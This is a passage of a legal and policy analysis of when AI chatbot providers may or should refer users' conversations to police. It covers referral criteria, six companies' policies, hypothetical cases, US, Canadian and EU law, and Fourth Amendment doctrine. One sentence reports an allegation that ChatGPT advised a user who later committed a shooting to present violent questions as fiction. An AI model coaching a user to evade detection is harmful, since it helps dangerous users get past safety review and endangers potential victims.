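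Most of the pressure on providers is now to report more. On December 3, 2026, a coalition of US prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies urging them to do more to stop people using chatbots to plan gun violence, according to AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). A company that fails to report a user who later kills someone faces letters like this one, lawsuits and a demand for an apology, but it usually won't hear about it if its report sends police to a horror writer's home for no reason.

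### Eight criteria for a justified referral

Cheon and colleagues try to work out what a good threshold would contain. They start from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. On this theory, people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and moving it elsewhere can violate those norms even if the information was never secret. A patient expects a doctor to tell a specialist about an illness, but not to tell an employer. Describing such a transfer requires identifying the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information and the condition under which it is shared. Changing any of these requires a new justification.

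When the provider sends Marek's conversation to the police, the conversation has a new recipient and a new purpose, which is to stop him rather than answer him. Cheon and colleagues therefore expect the provider to justify the disclosure, because they hold that a company may, by default, use a conversation only to reply to the user. They accept scanning and review to prevent abuse, provided the company discloses the scope and standards.

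The eight proposed criteria for justifying a referral come from a comparison of three sets of US rules that allow people to disclose confidential information to prevent harm: the health privacy rules known as HIPAA, the emergency disclosure rule for communications providers, and California's rules for psychotherapists. Each criterion is required, presumptive, or recommended. A referral that fails a required criterion is unjustified. A presumptive criterion allows narrow exceptions, which the company must publish beforehand. A recommended criterion gives users more protection, but a referral can be justified without it.

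| Criterion | What it asks | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Does the case involve serious harm to life or physical safety? | Required |
| Imminence | Is the harm about to happen? | Presumptive |
| Identifiable target | Is it clear which person, place or group is at risk? | Presumptive |
| Judgment | Does a person decide, using facts in the conversation, and has the company published which facts count? | Required |
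| Recipient | Do only risks to others go to the police? | Recommended |
| Minimal information | Does the company disclose what kinds of information it sends, and send only what is necessary? | Required |
| Later use | Does the state separately control use of the conversation to punish the user? | Recommended, for the state |
| Notice | Does the company publish its criteria and procedures beforehand, and tell the user about the referral once the danger has passed? | Publication required; telling the user recommended |

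The strength of each criterion depends partly on the older rules. All three sets of rules require serious harm and a judgment made in good faith or based on facts, so Cheon and colleagues require both. Only California's rules require an identifiable victim, so that criterion is presumptive. All three require some form of imminence, but Cheon and colleagues allow exceptions because a strict rule would miss someone who has plainly prepared an attack without setting a date. They also require human review, although none of the three sets of rules does, because automated judgments can be wrong and an arrest is hard to undo.

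The exception to the requirements of imminence and an identifiable target applies only if the conversation contains concrete evidence of means and preparation, such as buying a weapon or scouting a location. A person must also confirm that the user intends to attack and has a realistic chance of carrying it out.

These criteria might not have changed the decision about Van Rootselaar. If her June 2025 conversations contained violent scenarios but no date, target or preparation, they would not have met the criteria for a report. OpenAI says it would report the same account today, so its current threshold appears to be lower than the one Cheon and colleagues propose. They regard the case as a reason to allow the exception, since banning the account did not prevent the attack.

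One can also object to the presumption of privacy that Cheon and colleagues start from, which they acknowledge is a moral choice and not something they observed among users. A victim's family could instead start by asking a company that knew of a plan to justify its silence. The presumption seems sensible when a reviewer is guessing what an ambiguous message means, because the company knows far more about its methods than the user does and can do the user lasting harm. It is much less persuasive once someone has named a victim and picked up a knife.

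### What six companies say they will report

Cheon and colleagues applied their criteria to the six companies' 27 documents. They left out the criterion on later use, because only the state can meet it, and split the one on notice in two. This gave eight judgments for each company, or 48 in all. Three of the authors made each judgment independently, and the majority prevailed.

The three evaluators agreed on 41 of the 48 judgments, or 85%. They were unanimous about imminence, identifiable targets, who decides, who receives the report, and whether the company tells the user afterward. They disagreed most about how far companies limit the information they pass on, where they were unanimous for only three of the six companies. The agreement is respectable, but the evaluators had also helped to design the study, and they followed the same guidelines. As they acknowledge, their agreement shows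 that they applied the guidelines consistently, not that the guidelines are sound. Some of the agreement was also easy to reach, since no company promises to tell a user about a referral, which accounts for six unanimous judgments.

The companies describe what they may report in very different terms:

| Company | Dangers it may report | Information it may pass on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | Personal data, including use of its services |
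| Microsoft | Danger of death or serious injury; crimes against the company, its employees or its customers | "Limited information," which can include a user's content |
| Meta | A list of seven situations, including emergencies, fraud and threats to its own property | Unspecified |
| Anthropic | Serious harm to any person or to property | Inputs, outputs, actions and anything else it chooses |
| xAI | Threats to anyone's personal safety, or to rights and property | What users type and what the chatbot replies |
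| Google | Harm to the rights, property or safety of Google, its users or the public | Personal information |

OpenAI did best of the six companies. It was the only one to limit referrals to physical danger and to imminent risks, and the only one to set out the steps from detection to referral. But it does not publish the "structured criteria" its investigators use, so readers cannot tell which facts would lead it to call the police. None of the six companies requires an identifiable target for a referral.

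OpenAI's lead depends on which of its documents takes precedence. Its April 2026 post sets the narrow threshold in the table. Its US privacy policy, updated more than four months later, still lets the company share personal data with governments to protect its rights or property, or when it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms. Cheon and colleagues gave priority to the document that deals specifically with referrals. If the broad clauses take precedence instead, no company limits referrals to physical danger or to imminent risks, and Microsoft no longer counts as the only company that limits how much it sends.

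The priority rule was adopted only after a first round of judgments, in which all three evaluators had read the broad clauses as powers that OpenAI had kept. The seven judgments that the rule affected were then revisited. The rule is reasonable, since a specific promise is usually more informative than a general reservation, but OpenAI has never said that it follows this rule. A user who reads the privacy policy the way a lawyer might would conclude, as the evaluators first did, that OpenAI has kept those powers.

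The results for other companies also depend on how their statements are read. Microsoft's statement about emergencies comes from a question-and-answer page that covers the whole company and doesn't confirm that the statement applies to conversations with its chatbot, Copilot. Without that page, Microsoft would have no statement about imminent danger. Anthropic mentions imminent physical harm or death in its policy on government requests. If that passage also covers reports the company makes on its own initiative, Anthropic's position is somewhat clearer than the table suggests.

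Companies have reasons to keep their reporting rules vague. They can't list every danger in advance, and a company that publishes a narrow rule may be blamed or sued if it departs from it. A published rule might also teach dangerous users what to avoid saying. To address some of these concerns, Cheon and colleagues ask companies to disclose which facts count, such as a weapon or a date, while keeping the detection software secret. They point out that OpenAI and Meta already explain which conversations qualify for alerts to parents and trusted contacts, and who reviews them.

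OpenAI could fix the contradiction between its documents even more easily, by adding a sentence to its privacy policy saying that it applies the narrower threshold when reporting conversations. If it declines, users can reasonably assume that it wants to keep the wider power to report them.

### Four cases a reviewer might face

Suppose first that a user writes a murder scene, or rants about his boss and says he wants to kill him, but there is no weapon, date or sign of preparation. Cheon and colleagues would not report the user. At most, the provider might point him to counseling.

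That answer assumes the reviewer can recognize fiction and venting. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told Al Jazeera that current AI models cannot "reliably" do so, which is one reason to have a person read the surrounding conversation. People can be fooled too. If ChatGPT did advise Van Rootselaar to present her questions as fiction, a reviewer cannot clear a conversation just because the user calls it a story. It makes more sense for the reviewer to ask what the user wants from the story. A novelist usually cares about characters and plot, so a user who keeps steering it back to a real school and whether a real weapon would work there is more concerning, though some novelists do thorough research.

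The second case is much easier. A user writes that he has a knife and will attack a named person tonight. The harm is serious and imminent, and the victim is identifiable. Once a person has read the conversation and found the threat believable, the provider should send the police the threat and whatever they need to find the user and the person he threatened. It should leave out his medical questions and his complaints about his marriage unless they bear on the danger.

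The main problem with human review is that it takes time the victim may not have. OpenAI aims to review alerts to trusted contacts in under an hour, but its April post gives no such target for reports to the police. A provider that requires human review must have reviewers on duty at all hours and know which police force to call.

In the third case, a user writes that he has bought a gun to carry out an attack but mentions no place or date. Under a strict test of imminence, the provider would have to wait for him to say more, which he might never do. The narrow exception lets it report him now if a reviewer finds that he really intends the attack and could realistically carry it out. The case is serious because he bought the gun for an attack. Buying a gun would not be enough on its own, since many people own guns, and neither would a wish to hurt people.

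Marek falls between the second and third cases. He has bought a gun and identified his victim, but "the end of the month" could be three weeks away. A reviewer who reads "imminent" as "within hours" would wait, but waiting until the last week of the month assumes that Marek will keep to his schedule and keep writing to the AI. The exception allows the reviewer to report him without waiting, because he has a weapon and has said what he intends to do with it.

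In the fourth case, a man writes that he will kill his family and then himself. Cheon and colleagues would assess the two threats separately. If the threat to the family meets the threshold, the provider would report it to the police, leaving out the parts of the conversation that do not concern the danger to others. The provider would direct the risk of suicide to crisis support.

This separation is hard to carry out. The same officers will meet the same man, and they need to know that he expects to die because it affects how they approach him. It also makes his threat more believable, since prison will not deter a man who plans to kill himself. So in a combined case, the minimum that the police need often includes his suicidal statements. The provider can still withhold his history of depression, or the many nights on which he talked about dying and threatened nobody.

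### Police, a crisis line or the family

The four cases call for different recipients as well as different decisions. The NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 988 and 911* would reserve government reports for credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence that a person has reviewed. It would let providers decide what to do about disturbing conversations that are not clearly illegal. It suggests 988, the US crisis line, as a possible source of support when the violence seems connected to a personal crisis. Providers would have to publish a policy for escalating violent conversations and follow it, but would have no general duty to monitor users.

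From what is publicly known, Van Rootselaar's June 2025 conversations would probably have fallen into the middle group, so the framework would have left the decision with the same company leaders who made it. But OpenAI would have had to publish a policy beforehand, and others could have checked whether the company followed it.

A crisis line can help only people who call it, though a chatbot can display the number and encourage the user to dial. It is less useful for someone who is calmly planning to kill a manager and does not want help. But many cases that do not warrant a police report involve a person in distress, and offering them a conversation with a crisis line may do more good than a ban that ends their conversation with the chatbot.

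The disagreement over who should receive reports is sharpest for self-harm. OpenAI is the only company that has said it does not refer these cases to the police. Cheon and colleagues cite the patients who hid suicidal thoughts for fear of coercion, as well as warnings in other research that automated detection of suicide risk on social media can lead to confrontations with the police or needless commitment to a hospital. If a company sent officers to suicidal users, suicidal users could soon stop telling its chatbot anything.

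A good argument for reporting some self-harm cases is that a person who has taken an overdose and stopped typing will not call a crisis line, so somebody has to go to them. HIPAA permits a doctor to tell the police about a patient's risk of suicide for this kind of reason. Google includes suicide prevention among the emergencies in which it may give information to a government agency that asks. Cheon and colleagues recommend keeping self-harm cases away from the police, but they would allow a provider to contact emergency services that can reduce the risk.

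A sensible rule might be that providers don't report suicidal thoughts, or even vague plans, to the authorities, but call for medical help when an attempt seems to be under way and they can locate the person. In many places, however, the dispatcher may send police officers even if the provider asks for an ambulance.

Family and friends can be warned at a lower threshold than the police because a mistake usually does less harm. A mistaken alert may lead to an embarrassing conversation rather than the search or arrest that may follow a mistaken police report. Meta applies this reasoning to teenagers by alerting parents, after a manual review, when a conversation about self-harm is ambiguous. Adults who use ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature have also chosen the recipient in advance, which removes much of the privacy objection.

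Relatives may be able to help in ways a crisis line cannot, such as locking up a gun or staying the night. But most of these alerts concern self-harm, and extending them to violence would be riskier. A parent who confronts a child about a threat may calm the child or provoke an attack. The relative may also be the intended victim. Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother before she went to the school. If a conversation suggests that someone at home is in danger, the person who receives the warning will also need protection, which a provider cannot supply.

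## When the law lets providers report and police use the report

Once a reviewer decides to report Marek to the police, the provider needs a legal basis for handing over what he wrote. In the United States, it would need to check the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which restricts what communications companies may reveal about their customers. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, may also limit what officers can do with the report. A court would ask whether Marek has a constitutional privacy interest in his chats and, because the amendment binds only the government, whether the provider searched them for its own reasons or for the state's.

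### What the Stored Communications Act allows

Section 2702 of the Act, which FindLaw reproduces, bars companies that offer a communication service to the public from knowingly revealing the contents of stored messages to anyone. Companies that store or process data for customers face a similar ban. Neither kind of company may give the government a customer's other records, such as a name or address, unless an exception applies.

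The emergency exception fits Marek's case best. The provider must believe in good faith that the emergency "requires disclosure without delay," but the danger doesn't have to be immediate. The exception used to require an "immediate" danger, but Congress dropped that word in 2002. A provider could therefore report Marek three weeks before the end of the month, on the ground that the police need the time to find him and the gun. If he turns out to have been joking, the provider has still obeyed the law as long as it honestly believed in the danger.

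The exception covers only communications "relating to the emergency," so it would not let the provider send Marek's questions about his health. It also covers only death and injury. Anthropic, Google and xAI reserve a right to report harm to property, but they would need another exception to do so.

Consent permits much broader disclosure. A provider may disclose a message if the person who wrote it lawfully consents, and companies usually look for that consent in their own terms. According to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026), OpenAI argued in August that a user suing it had accepted terms and a privacy policy under which prompts might go to third parties. De Mello Barreto doubts that a privacy policy is enough. If it is, a vague policy is more useful to a provider than a precise one, because a promise to report only imminent violence would narrow the consent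 the provider could claim. That may be one reason OpenAI keeps broad clauses in its privacy policy alongside its narrower threshold for reporting.

The Act's remaining exceptions are a poor fit for reports of dangerous users. A provider may disclose what it must to protect its own rights or property, which would cover a user who attacks its servers but hardly one who threatens a warehouse manager. It may also give the police contents that it obtained "inadvertently" and that appear to concern a crime. That wording suits a technician who comes across a confession while repairing a mailbox, but a company that runs classifiers to look for threats would struggle to call what it finds inadvertent. When Anthropic reported the chikungunya researchers, whose work put nobody in immediate danger, consent was probably its best legal ground, if the Act applied at all.

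Marek could sue a provider that went beyond the exceptions, but that violation alone would not keep his messages out of a criminal trial, because the Act does not offer exclusion of evidence as a remedy. To have them excluded, he would have to show that the government violated the Constitution.

Congress also requires the Attorney General to report each year to the judiciary committees of both houses on disclosures made to the Justice Department under the emergency exception. The report must include the number of accounts the department received information about and a summary of the basis for disclosure in cases where providers disclosed contents and investigators closed the case without charges. Those summaries would be the closest thing to an official list of false alarms, but they leave out reports to state and local police and don't separate disclosures that officers requested from those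 that providers volunteered.

### Whether the Act covers chatbots

Cheon and colleagues leave open whether the Act regulates AI companies. According to an analysis in Lawfare, Congress had two kinds of business in mind. Providers of an "electronic communication service," such as email companies, let people send and receive messages. Providers of a "remote computing service" store or process data for the public.

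*Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that AI companies belong in one or both categories. For more than 20 years, courts have treated the traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communication, even though only a computer is at the other end. They have also treated the words people type into a search engine as the contents of a communication. A prompt is much the same thing, and so is the chatbot's reply. Salgado and Pell, two specialists in surveillance law, reach the same conclusion from the Act's legislative history. In a passage quoted in course slides from Stanford, they write that information can be a communication "even if there is no second party or communicant."

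Federal investigators have acted as though this is right. When a Homeland Security agent sought a ChatGPT user's records in 2025, the affidavit relied on the Act's provisions for getting customers' data. Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may simply have reused the wording of an old email warrant.

The text also supports the opposite reading. The ban on disclosure by remote computing companies applies only if a company holds the data solely to store or process it for the customer, and has no authority to look at it to provide other services. A company that trains its models on users' chats may not meet that description. In 2024, a California appeals court held that Snap and Meta fell outside the Act because they used customers' content for their own business, and the state's supreme court then took up the case. The Act also lets the intended recipient of a message consent to its disclosure.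 If the chatbot is more than a tool the user operates, and the AI company is the recipient of the prompt, the company can consent to the disclosure itself and the ban has very little effect.

If the Act did not apply, a provider could voluntarily disclose any conversation, subject to its own promises and state law. The police could also try to get conversations with a subpoena, which requires much less evidence than a warrant. Applying the Act would restrict both, but it might have a drawback because, as Pervaiz (2026) points out, the same definitions shape Section 702, the US law on foreign-intelligence surveillance. A provider deciding what to do about Marek would be safest assuming that the Act applies and staying within the emergency exception, because such a report would be lawful under either reading.

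### Canada and the European Union

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, PIPEDA, is more permissive. A company may report a user to a government institution on its own initiative, without consent, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a crime that someone has committed or is about to commit. A separate ground covers emergencies that threaten a person's life, health or security. A company that relies on the emergency ground must promptly tell the user in writing about the disclosure, but none of the six companies that Cheon and colleagues studied promises to do this.

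Canadian privacy law probably did not stop OpenAI from reporting Van Rootselaar in June 2025. OpenAI has said it did not report because the case did not meet its own threshold, but if it saw no credible plan, it might also have doubted that it had reasonable grounds to report.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation lets a company process personal data to protect someone's life or to pursue a legitimate interest that the user's rights do not outweigh. Its preamble gives reporting possible crimes to the authorities as an example of such an interest. The Digital Services Act makes some reports compulsory. A hosting service, meaning one that stores information for its users, must promptly notify the authorities if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The Act also forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor. Lawyers can dispute whether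 a private chat with a bot counts as hosting, but Anthropic publishes transparency reports under the Act.

### Privacy in records that a company holds

The modern test for a search comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents attached a listening device to the outside of a public phone booth and recorded a gambler's side of his calls. The Supreme Court held that this was a search although nobody had entered the booth, because the Fourth Amendment "protects people, not places." Courts still use the wording from a concurring opinion, under which the government conducts a search when it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

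The Court soon decided that people generally lose that expectation when they hand information to a company. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), investigators had used subpoenas to get a suspected bootlegger's checks and deposit slips from his banks. The Court ruled against him because he had given the banks the information voluntarily and had taken the risk that they would pass it on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the police suspected a man of robbing a woman and then making threatening calls to her. At their request, and without a warrant, the phone company recorded the numbers he dialed from home. The Court held that he had no claim to privacy in those numbers because he had given them to the company by dialing. These two decisions are the foundation of the third-party doctrine.

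Read broadly, the doctrine would defeat Marek's objections, because he typed everything into a company's system. But in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to apply it to email. The government had obtained about 27,000 of a businessman's emails from his internet provider without a warrant. The court held that he had a reasonable expectation of privacy in them, and that the Stored Communications Act was unconstitutional to the extent it allowed the government to demand emails without a warrant. The bank in *Miller* had received the customer's information to use in its own business, while an email provider only carries messages to someone else.

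The judges in *Warshak* added a qualification that is very important for AI companies. They said a provider might defeat its customers' expectation of privacy by announcing that it intended to audit, inspect and monitor their emails.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court limited the third-party doctrine. Police investigating robberies at Radio Shack stores had obtained records of which cell towers Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The Court held, five to four, that getting seven days or more of such records was a search. It reasoned that the records gave police "an intimate window into a person's life," existed for nearly everyone who had a phone, and let officers reconstruct movements from long before anyone was a suspect. Carpenter also had not really chosen to share them, since a phone creates them whenever it is on and people can hardly live without one.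 The Court called its decision narrow and did not overrule *Miller* or *Smith*.

### The Supreme Court's 2026 ruling

Eight years later, the Supreme Court extended *Carpenter* considerably in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). In 2019, a man robbed a Virginia credit union of $195,000, and the police had no suspect. They obtained a warrant ordering Google to identify phones that had been within 150 meters of the building around the time of the robbery. The data came from Location History, an optional Google service that logged a phone's position roughly every two minutes, to within about 20 meters. Google first produced anonymous data on 19 users. Officers narrowed the list to nine and then to three. Google then named those three, including Okello Chatrie.

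On June 29, 2026, the Court held that the police had conducted a search. Justice Kagan wrote for five justices, and Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons. The government had argued that two hours of data was too little to matter. Kagan answered that the Fourth Amendment has never depended on how much officers find, and that what a search turns up does not determine whether it is lawful. The same reasoning would prevent the police from defending a search of chat logs by arguing that they read only one conversation.

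The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to share his location, since only about a third of Google's account holders had turned on Location History and people could evidently manage without it. Kagan replied that almost everything on a smartphone requires some opting in, including sending an email, and that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do." She also described Location History as a personal journal and compared it to emails, documents, photographs and calendars that users regard as their own even though Google stores them.

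The Court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid. In a footnote, it kept an older exception that lets police search without a warrant in an emergency. Marek would therefore have little protection under *Chatrie* if a provider told officers that he planned to shoot someone that night and they demanded his location from his phone company.

Gorsuch would have abandoned the *Katz* test and asked whether the data was Chatrie's property. He concluded that it was, because Chatrie could edit, export and delete it, and Google had promised to protect it from unauthorized access. Many chatbot users can also delete and export their conversations, so this approach might protect those conversations even if a majority of the Court found that users had no reasonable expectation of privacy in them.

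### Whether the reasoning reaches chat logs

De Mello Barreto draws three factors from *Carpenter* and applies them to AI: how revealing the information is, how much it covers, and whether people can avoid creating it.

A chat log can reveal far more than a record of someone's movements. Location data may show that a man visited a psychiatrist, while his chats may contain what he would have told the psychiatrist. Waldvogel and De Vynck note in *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* that these exchanges can be richer evidence than search logs because they are so intimate. The logs cover hundreds of millions of people and may go back years. Some reveal little, since many users ask only about everyday things like recipes, but the police cannot know which ones before they look.

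In March 2025, de Mello Barreto considered the remaining factor the weakest for users, because people type each prompt deliberately. *Chatrie* has since made it matter much less that a service is optional. Prompts still differ from Location History, which ran in the background whether or not the phone's owner was using it, because a user who threatens a manager in a prompt has to type the threat.

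Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, combine the cases into what is probably the best argument for the user. They warn that *Chatrie* alone is not enough because it concerns location. *Warshak* protects written content that a company stores, and *Chatrie* defeats the reply that the user gave up that protection by using the service. Kagan compared a map of a person's travels to a personal journal, and a chat log is even more like one.

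The government's best argument is that the AI company is the recipient of the message. Marek sent his words to the provider's own system, not through it to a friend, and the system used them to compose an answer, much as the bank in *Miller* used its customer's checks. Justice Alito, dissenting in *Chatrie*, argued that if Chatrie had written a private memoir about his crimes, he could not object if the police asked his proofreader whether he had been at the credit union. The example suits chatbots well, since many people use them as proofreaders. But a human proofreader has read the memoir and can choose to talk about it, while nobody at the provider has read most users' chats. The argument therefore depends on whether a court sees the chatbot as somebody the user confided in or as software the user was writing with.

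The provider's published warnings could also affect the outcome. Kagan pointed out that Google's prompts had not told users how it might give their locations to the government. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, say publicly that they monitor conversations and may report users. The criteria that Cheon and colleagues propose require companies to publish their rules for referrals, but the more clearly a company warns its users, the weaker their claim to privacy may become under *Warshak*'s qualification. A court could avoid that result by treating the warning as notice of a narrow exception for emergencies, so that users can still reasonably expect privacy the rest of the time. That seems the better reading, since otherwise a company could remove its users' constitutional protection by changing its published policy.

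Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, an account of a lawyers' panel, warns that a user who connects a chatbot to third-party plug-ins or layers of AI agents may have a weaker claim because so many companies can then see the data.

When the police demand a chat log from a provider, the user now has the stronger argument. The digital-rights group EFF goes further, arguing that the Fourth Amendment already requires a warrant. EFF may be right, but the courts have not decided that.

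### What courts have said about chatbot records

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (May 2026) found no federal decision on whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories. In mid-July, after *Chatrie*, Suarez and Mieczkowski still described the law as unsettled. But judges have commented on chatbot privacy in other kinds of cases, and several of those comments are unfavorable to users.

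In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff in Manhattan ruled that a defendant named Heppner could not keep his conversations with Claude from prosecutors. Heppner had used Claude to write up his defense strategy and claimed attorney-client privilege. Cohen & Gresser's *SDNY Rules That AI-Generated Documents Are Not Privileged* reports that Rakoff rejected the claim because Claude is not an attorney and because Anthropic's privacy policy had notified Heppner that the conversations were not confidential. Jones Day's *Federal Court Rules That a Defendant's Communications With Generative AI Are Not Privileged* (2026) quotes the judge as finding that AI users lack "substantial privacy interests" in conversations with a publicly accessible platform.

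A month earlier, Judge Sidney Stein had ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs, with identifying details removed, in the New York Times's copyright suit. According to an opinion piece in Common Dreams, he considered users' privacy interests weaker than those of people whose calls the government wiretaps. His reported reason, which is almost word for word the reasoning of *Miller*, was that the users had voluntarily given their words to a company that kept them in the ordinary course of business.

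Neither ruling carries much weight on the Fourth Amendment, though prosecutors will cite both. A person can have a reasonable expectation of privacy in a diary without any privilege to withhold it from a court, and a civil judge who orders the release of anonymous logs is not deciding what the police may take without a warrant. Both judges also ruled before *Chatrie* weakened the idea that using a service amounts to sharing with the government. In June 2026, another Manhattan judge let a warrant for a securities-fraud defendant's ChatGPT records stand and postponed ruling on his privilege claims.

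Investigators have been getting warrants anyway. OpenAI requires one for the content of conversations, while xAI's policy also lists subpoenas and court orders. The FBI obtained a suspect's prompts from xAI with a warrant. The 2025 warrant to OpenAI came from agents investigating child exploitation who knew their suspect only by an online username. The suspect had told an undercover officer about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, and the warrant ordered OpenAI to identify the user who had typed that question.

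Pfefferkorn infers that OpenAI could also produce a list of everyone who had typed a given prompt. A warrant for such a list would face serious objections. In 2024, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and neighboring states, struck down a location warrant like the one in *Chatrie* as a general warrant. A general warrant lets officers search everyone's records in the hope of finding a suspect. A judge would be even less likely to approve a warrant to scan every ChatGPT conversation for threats, but OpenAI does this every day without a warrant, and the police may receive what it finds.

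### When a company's search becomes the government's

Police can use a provider's report because of the private search doctrine. A private party that searches on its own initiative cannot violate the Fourth Amendment, and the police may look at whatever it has already found. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express employees opened a damaged package, found bags of white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents could look at the contents without a warrant because they learned nothing the employees had not already learned. A search that went further would have needed its own justification.

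Marek is in the same position as the sender of that package. *Chatrie* may give him a privacy interest in his chats, but the police in that case had demanded the data, whereas Marek's provider found the threat by itself and volunteered it. His lawyer could point out that Kagan sometimes wrote more broadly, of officers who "access" or "acquire" location data, but nothing in the opinion suggests that the Court meant to overrule *Jacobsen* in passing.

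The protection disappears if the company is acting for the state. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules required railroads to test the blood and urine of crews after serious accidents and allowed some other tests. The Court treated even the optional tests as government searches because the rules had removed legal obstacles to testing, made clear that the government wanted it, and given officials a right to the results. In his *Chatrie* opinion, Gorsuch relied on *Skinner* for the point that officers conduct a search when they enlist a private company to look on their behalf.

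In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, considered how this applies to online companies. Yahoo had investigated accounts trading in child sexual abuse from the Philippines, identified Carsten Rosenow as a customer, and reported him. Rosenow argued that Yahoo was a government agent because federal law requires companies to report such material. The court disagreed, writing in a passage de Mello Barreto quotes that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching." The statute did not require Yahoo to search, and Yahoo had its own business reasons for keeping abuse off its service.

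AI companies can make the same argument, since a chatbot that helps murderers is bad for business. In December 2026, US prosecutors sent them a letter urging them to do more about gun violence. This probably doesn't change the argument, because the companies still decide whom to search and how. An agreement on which phrases to flag, backed by a threat of prosecution, would look much more like *Skinner*.

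The risk is more immediate in individual cases. Suppose the police receive the report on Marek, decide they cannot arrest him yet, and ask the provider to keep reading his chats and call if he mentions the manager again. The provider would then be watching a named suspect at the government's request, and a court could well treat its reading as a government search. Officers who want continued surveillance should ask a judge for it. The provider can safely keep applying its ordinary rules to Marek's account and report him again if he meets the threshold again.

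### Text that no employee has read

*Jacobsen* lets officers see what the private party saw. Courts disagree about how this rule applies when only a computer has examined the material, and most of the cases concern child abuse images that software identified by their digital fingerprints.

In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email. AOL forwarded the email to NCMEC without opening it, and an NCMEC analyst opened the email and all four images. The Tenth Circuit, in an opinion by then-Judge Gorsuch, held that NCMEC was part of the government or acted as its agent. The court also held that NCMEC went beyond AOL's search and conducted its own when it opened the email and the other three images.

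In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit ruled it unconstitutional for a police officer to open, without a warrant, four images that Luke Wilson had attached to his emails. Google's software had matched all four, but no Google employee had opened his copies. The court reasoned that the officer learned what the images showed, while Google's report had given only a match and a general label. A California state court had already ruled the opposite way in a separate prosecution of Wilson. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit in New York agreed with the Ninth, but it let prosecutors use the evidence because the police had acted in good faith.

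The Fifth and Sixth Circuits disagree. In *United States v. Reddick* (2018) and a 2020 case also called *United States v. Miller*, they held that an officer who opens a matched file merely confirms what the software had already established. In their view, a fingerprint match is so reliable that the officer learns almost nothing new.

That argument is much weaker for chatbots. A fingerprint match shows that a file is the same as one somebody has already examined, while a classifier's flag on Marek's conversation is a guess about what new words mean, and most guesses about rare dangers are wrong. If a provider sent the police flagged conversations that none of its staff had read, officers would learn a great deal by reading them, so even a court that followed the Fifth Circuit on images might require a warrant.

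Human review therefore has a legal benefit as well as a practical one. Once a reviewer has read the threatening messages, officers can read the same messages without going beyond the private search. The benefit does not extend to the rest of the account, so if a provider attaches two years of unread chats to its report, police in New York or California may not be able to open them lawfully. Sending only what the reviewer read and relied on is wiser, and it also keeps the provider within the emergency exception. Officers can use that excerpt to seek a warrant for anything else they need.

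Courts often admit evidence that the police gathered in the honest and reasonable belief that they were acting lawfully, even if that belief was mistaken, as in *Maher*. A lower court had admitted Chatrie's location data on the same basis, and the Supreme Court left that issue undecided. The emergency exception also lets officers act without a warrant when a threat is urgent enough. The rules will matter most when the police had time to seek a warrant but didn't.

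### What a legislature could require

Under the distinction in *Rosenow*, a law requiring AI providers to report credible threats they happen to discover would probably survive a Fourth Amendment challenge, as long as it left them free not to look for threats. The federal law on child abuse images has survived on that basis. The drawback, as de Mello Barreto notes, is that companies may stop looking.

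A reporting law would also have to be consistent with the Stored Communications Act. The Act has an exception for reports to NCMEC, but none for reports required by state law. If a state required providers to report threats that fell short of an emergency, a provider could argue that federal law forbade it to comply. Only Congress could add an exception to the Act for these reports.

A duty to search is much riskier. Under *Skinner*, a provider that scanned chats because a statute required it would be searching everyone on the government's behalf, without a warrant or any suspicion. The Court upheld the railroad tests in *Skinner* because it accepted that preventing train crashes was a special need beyond ordinary policing. Supporters of mandatory scanning could say the same about preventing massacres. But in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), a public hospital had tested pregnant patients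 for cocaine and passed the results to the police. The hospital said it wanted to get the women into treatment. The Court held the tests unconstitutional without the patients' consent, because their immediate purpose was to produce evidence for the police. A scanning law would face the same objection if it sent results straight to detectives. It would stand a better chance if it sent them to a crisis service and barred prosecutors from using them.

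A law requiring providers to scan chats could weaken the prosecutions it was meant to support. At present, a court will usually treat a threat that OpenAI finds as the product of a private search. If the law compelled the same scan, a defendant could ask the court to exclude the messages. This problem would not arise if courts decided that the third-party doctrine covers chat logs, because scanning them would then not count as a search.

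Congress could instead require providers to keep records and leave the police to obtain them case by case. This would follow the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which requires banks to record customers' identities and transactions and to report some of them to the government. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). According to De Mello Barreto, the Court was persuaded because officials still needed legal process to see the records, the rules covered particular kinds of transactions, and the records had a clear connection to law enforcement. Two justices in the majority warned that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions.

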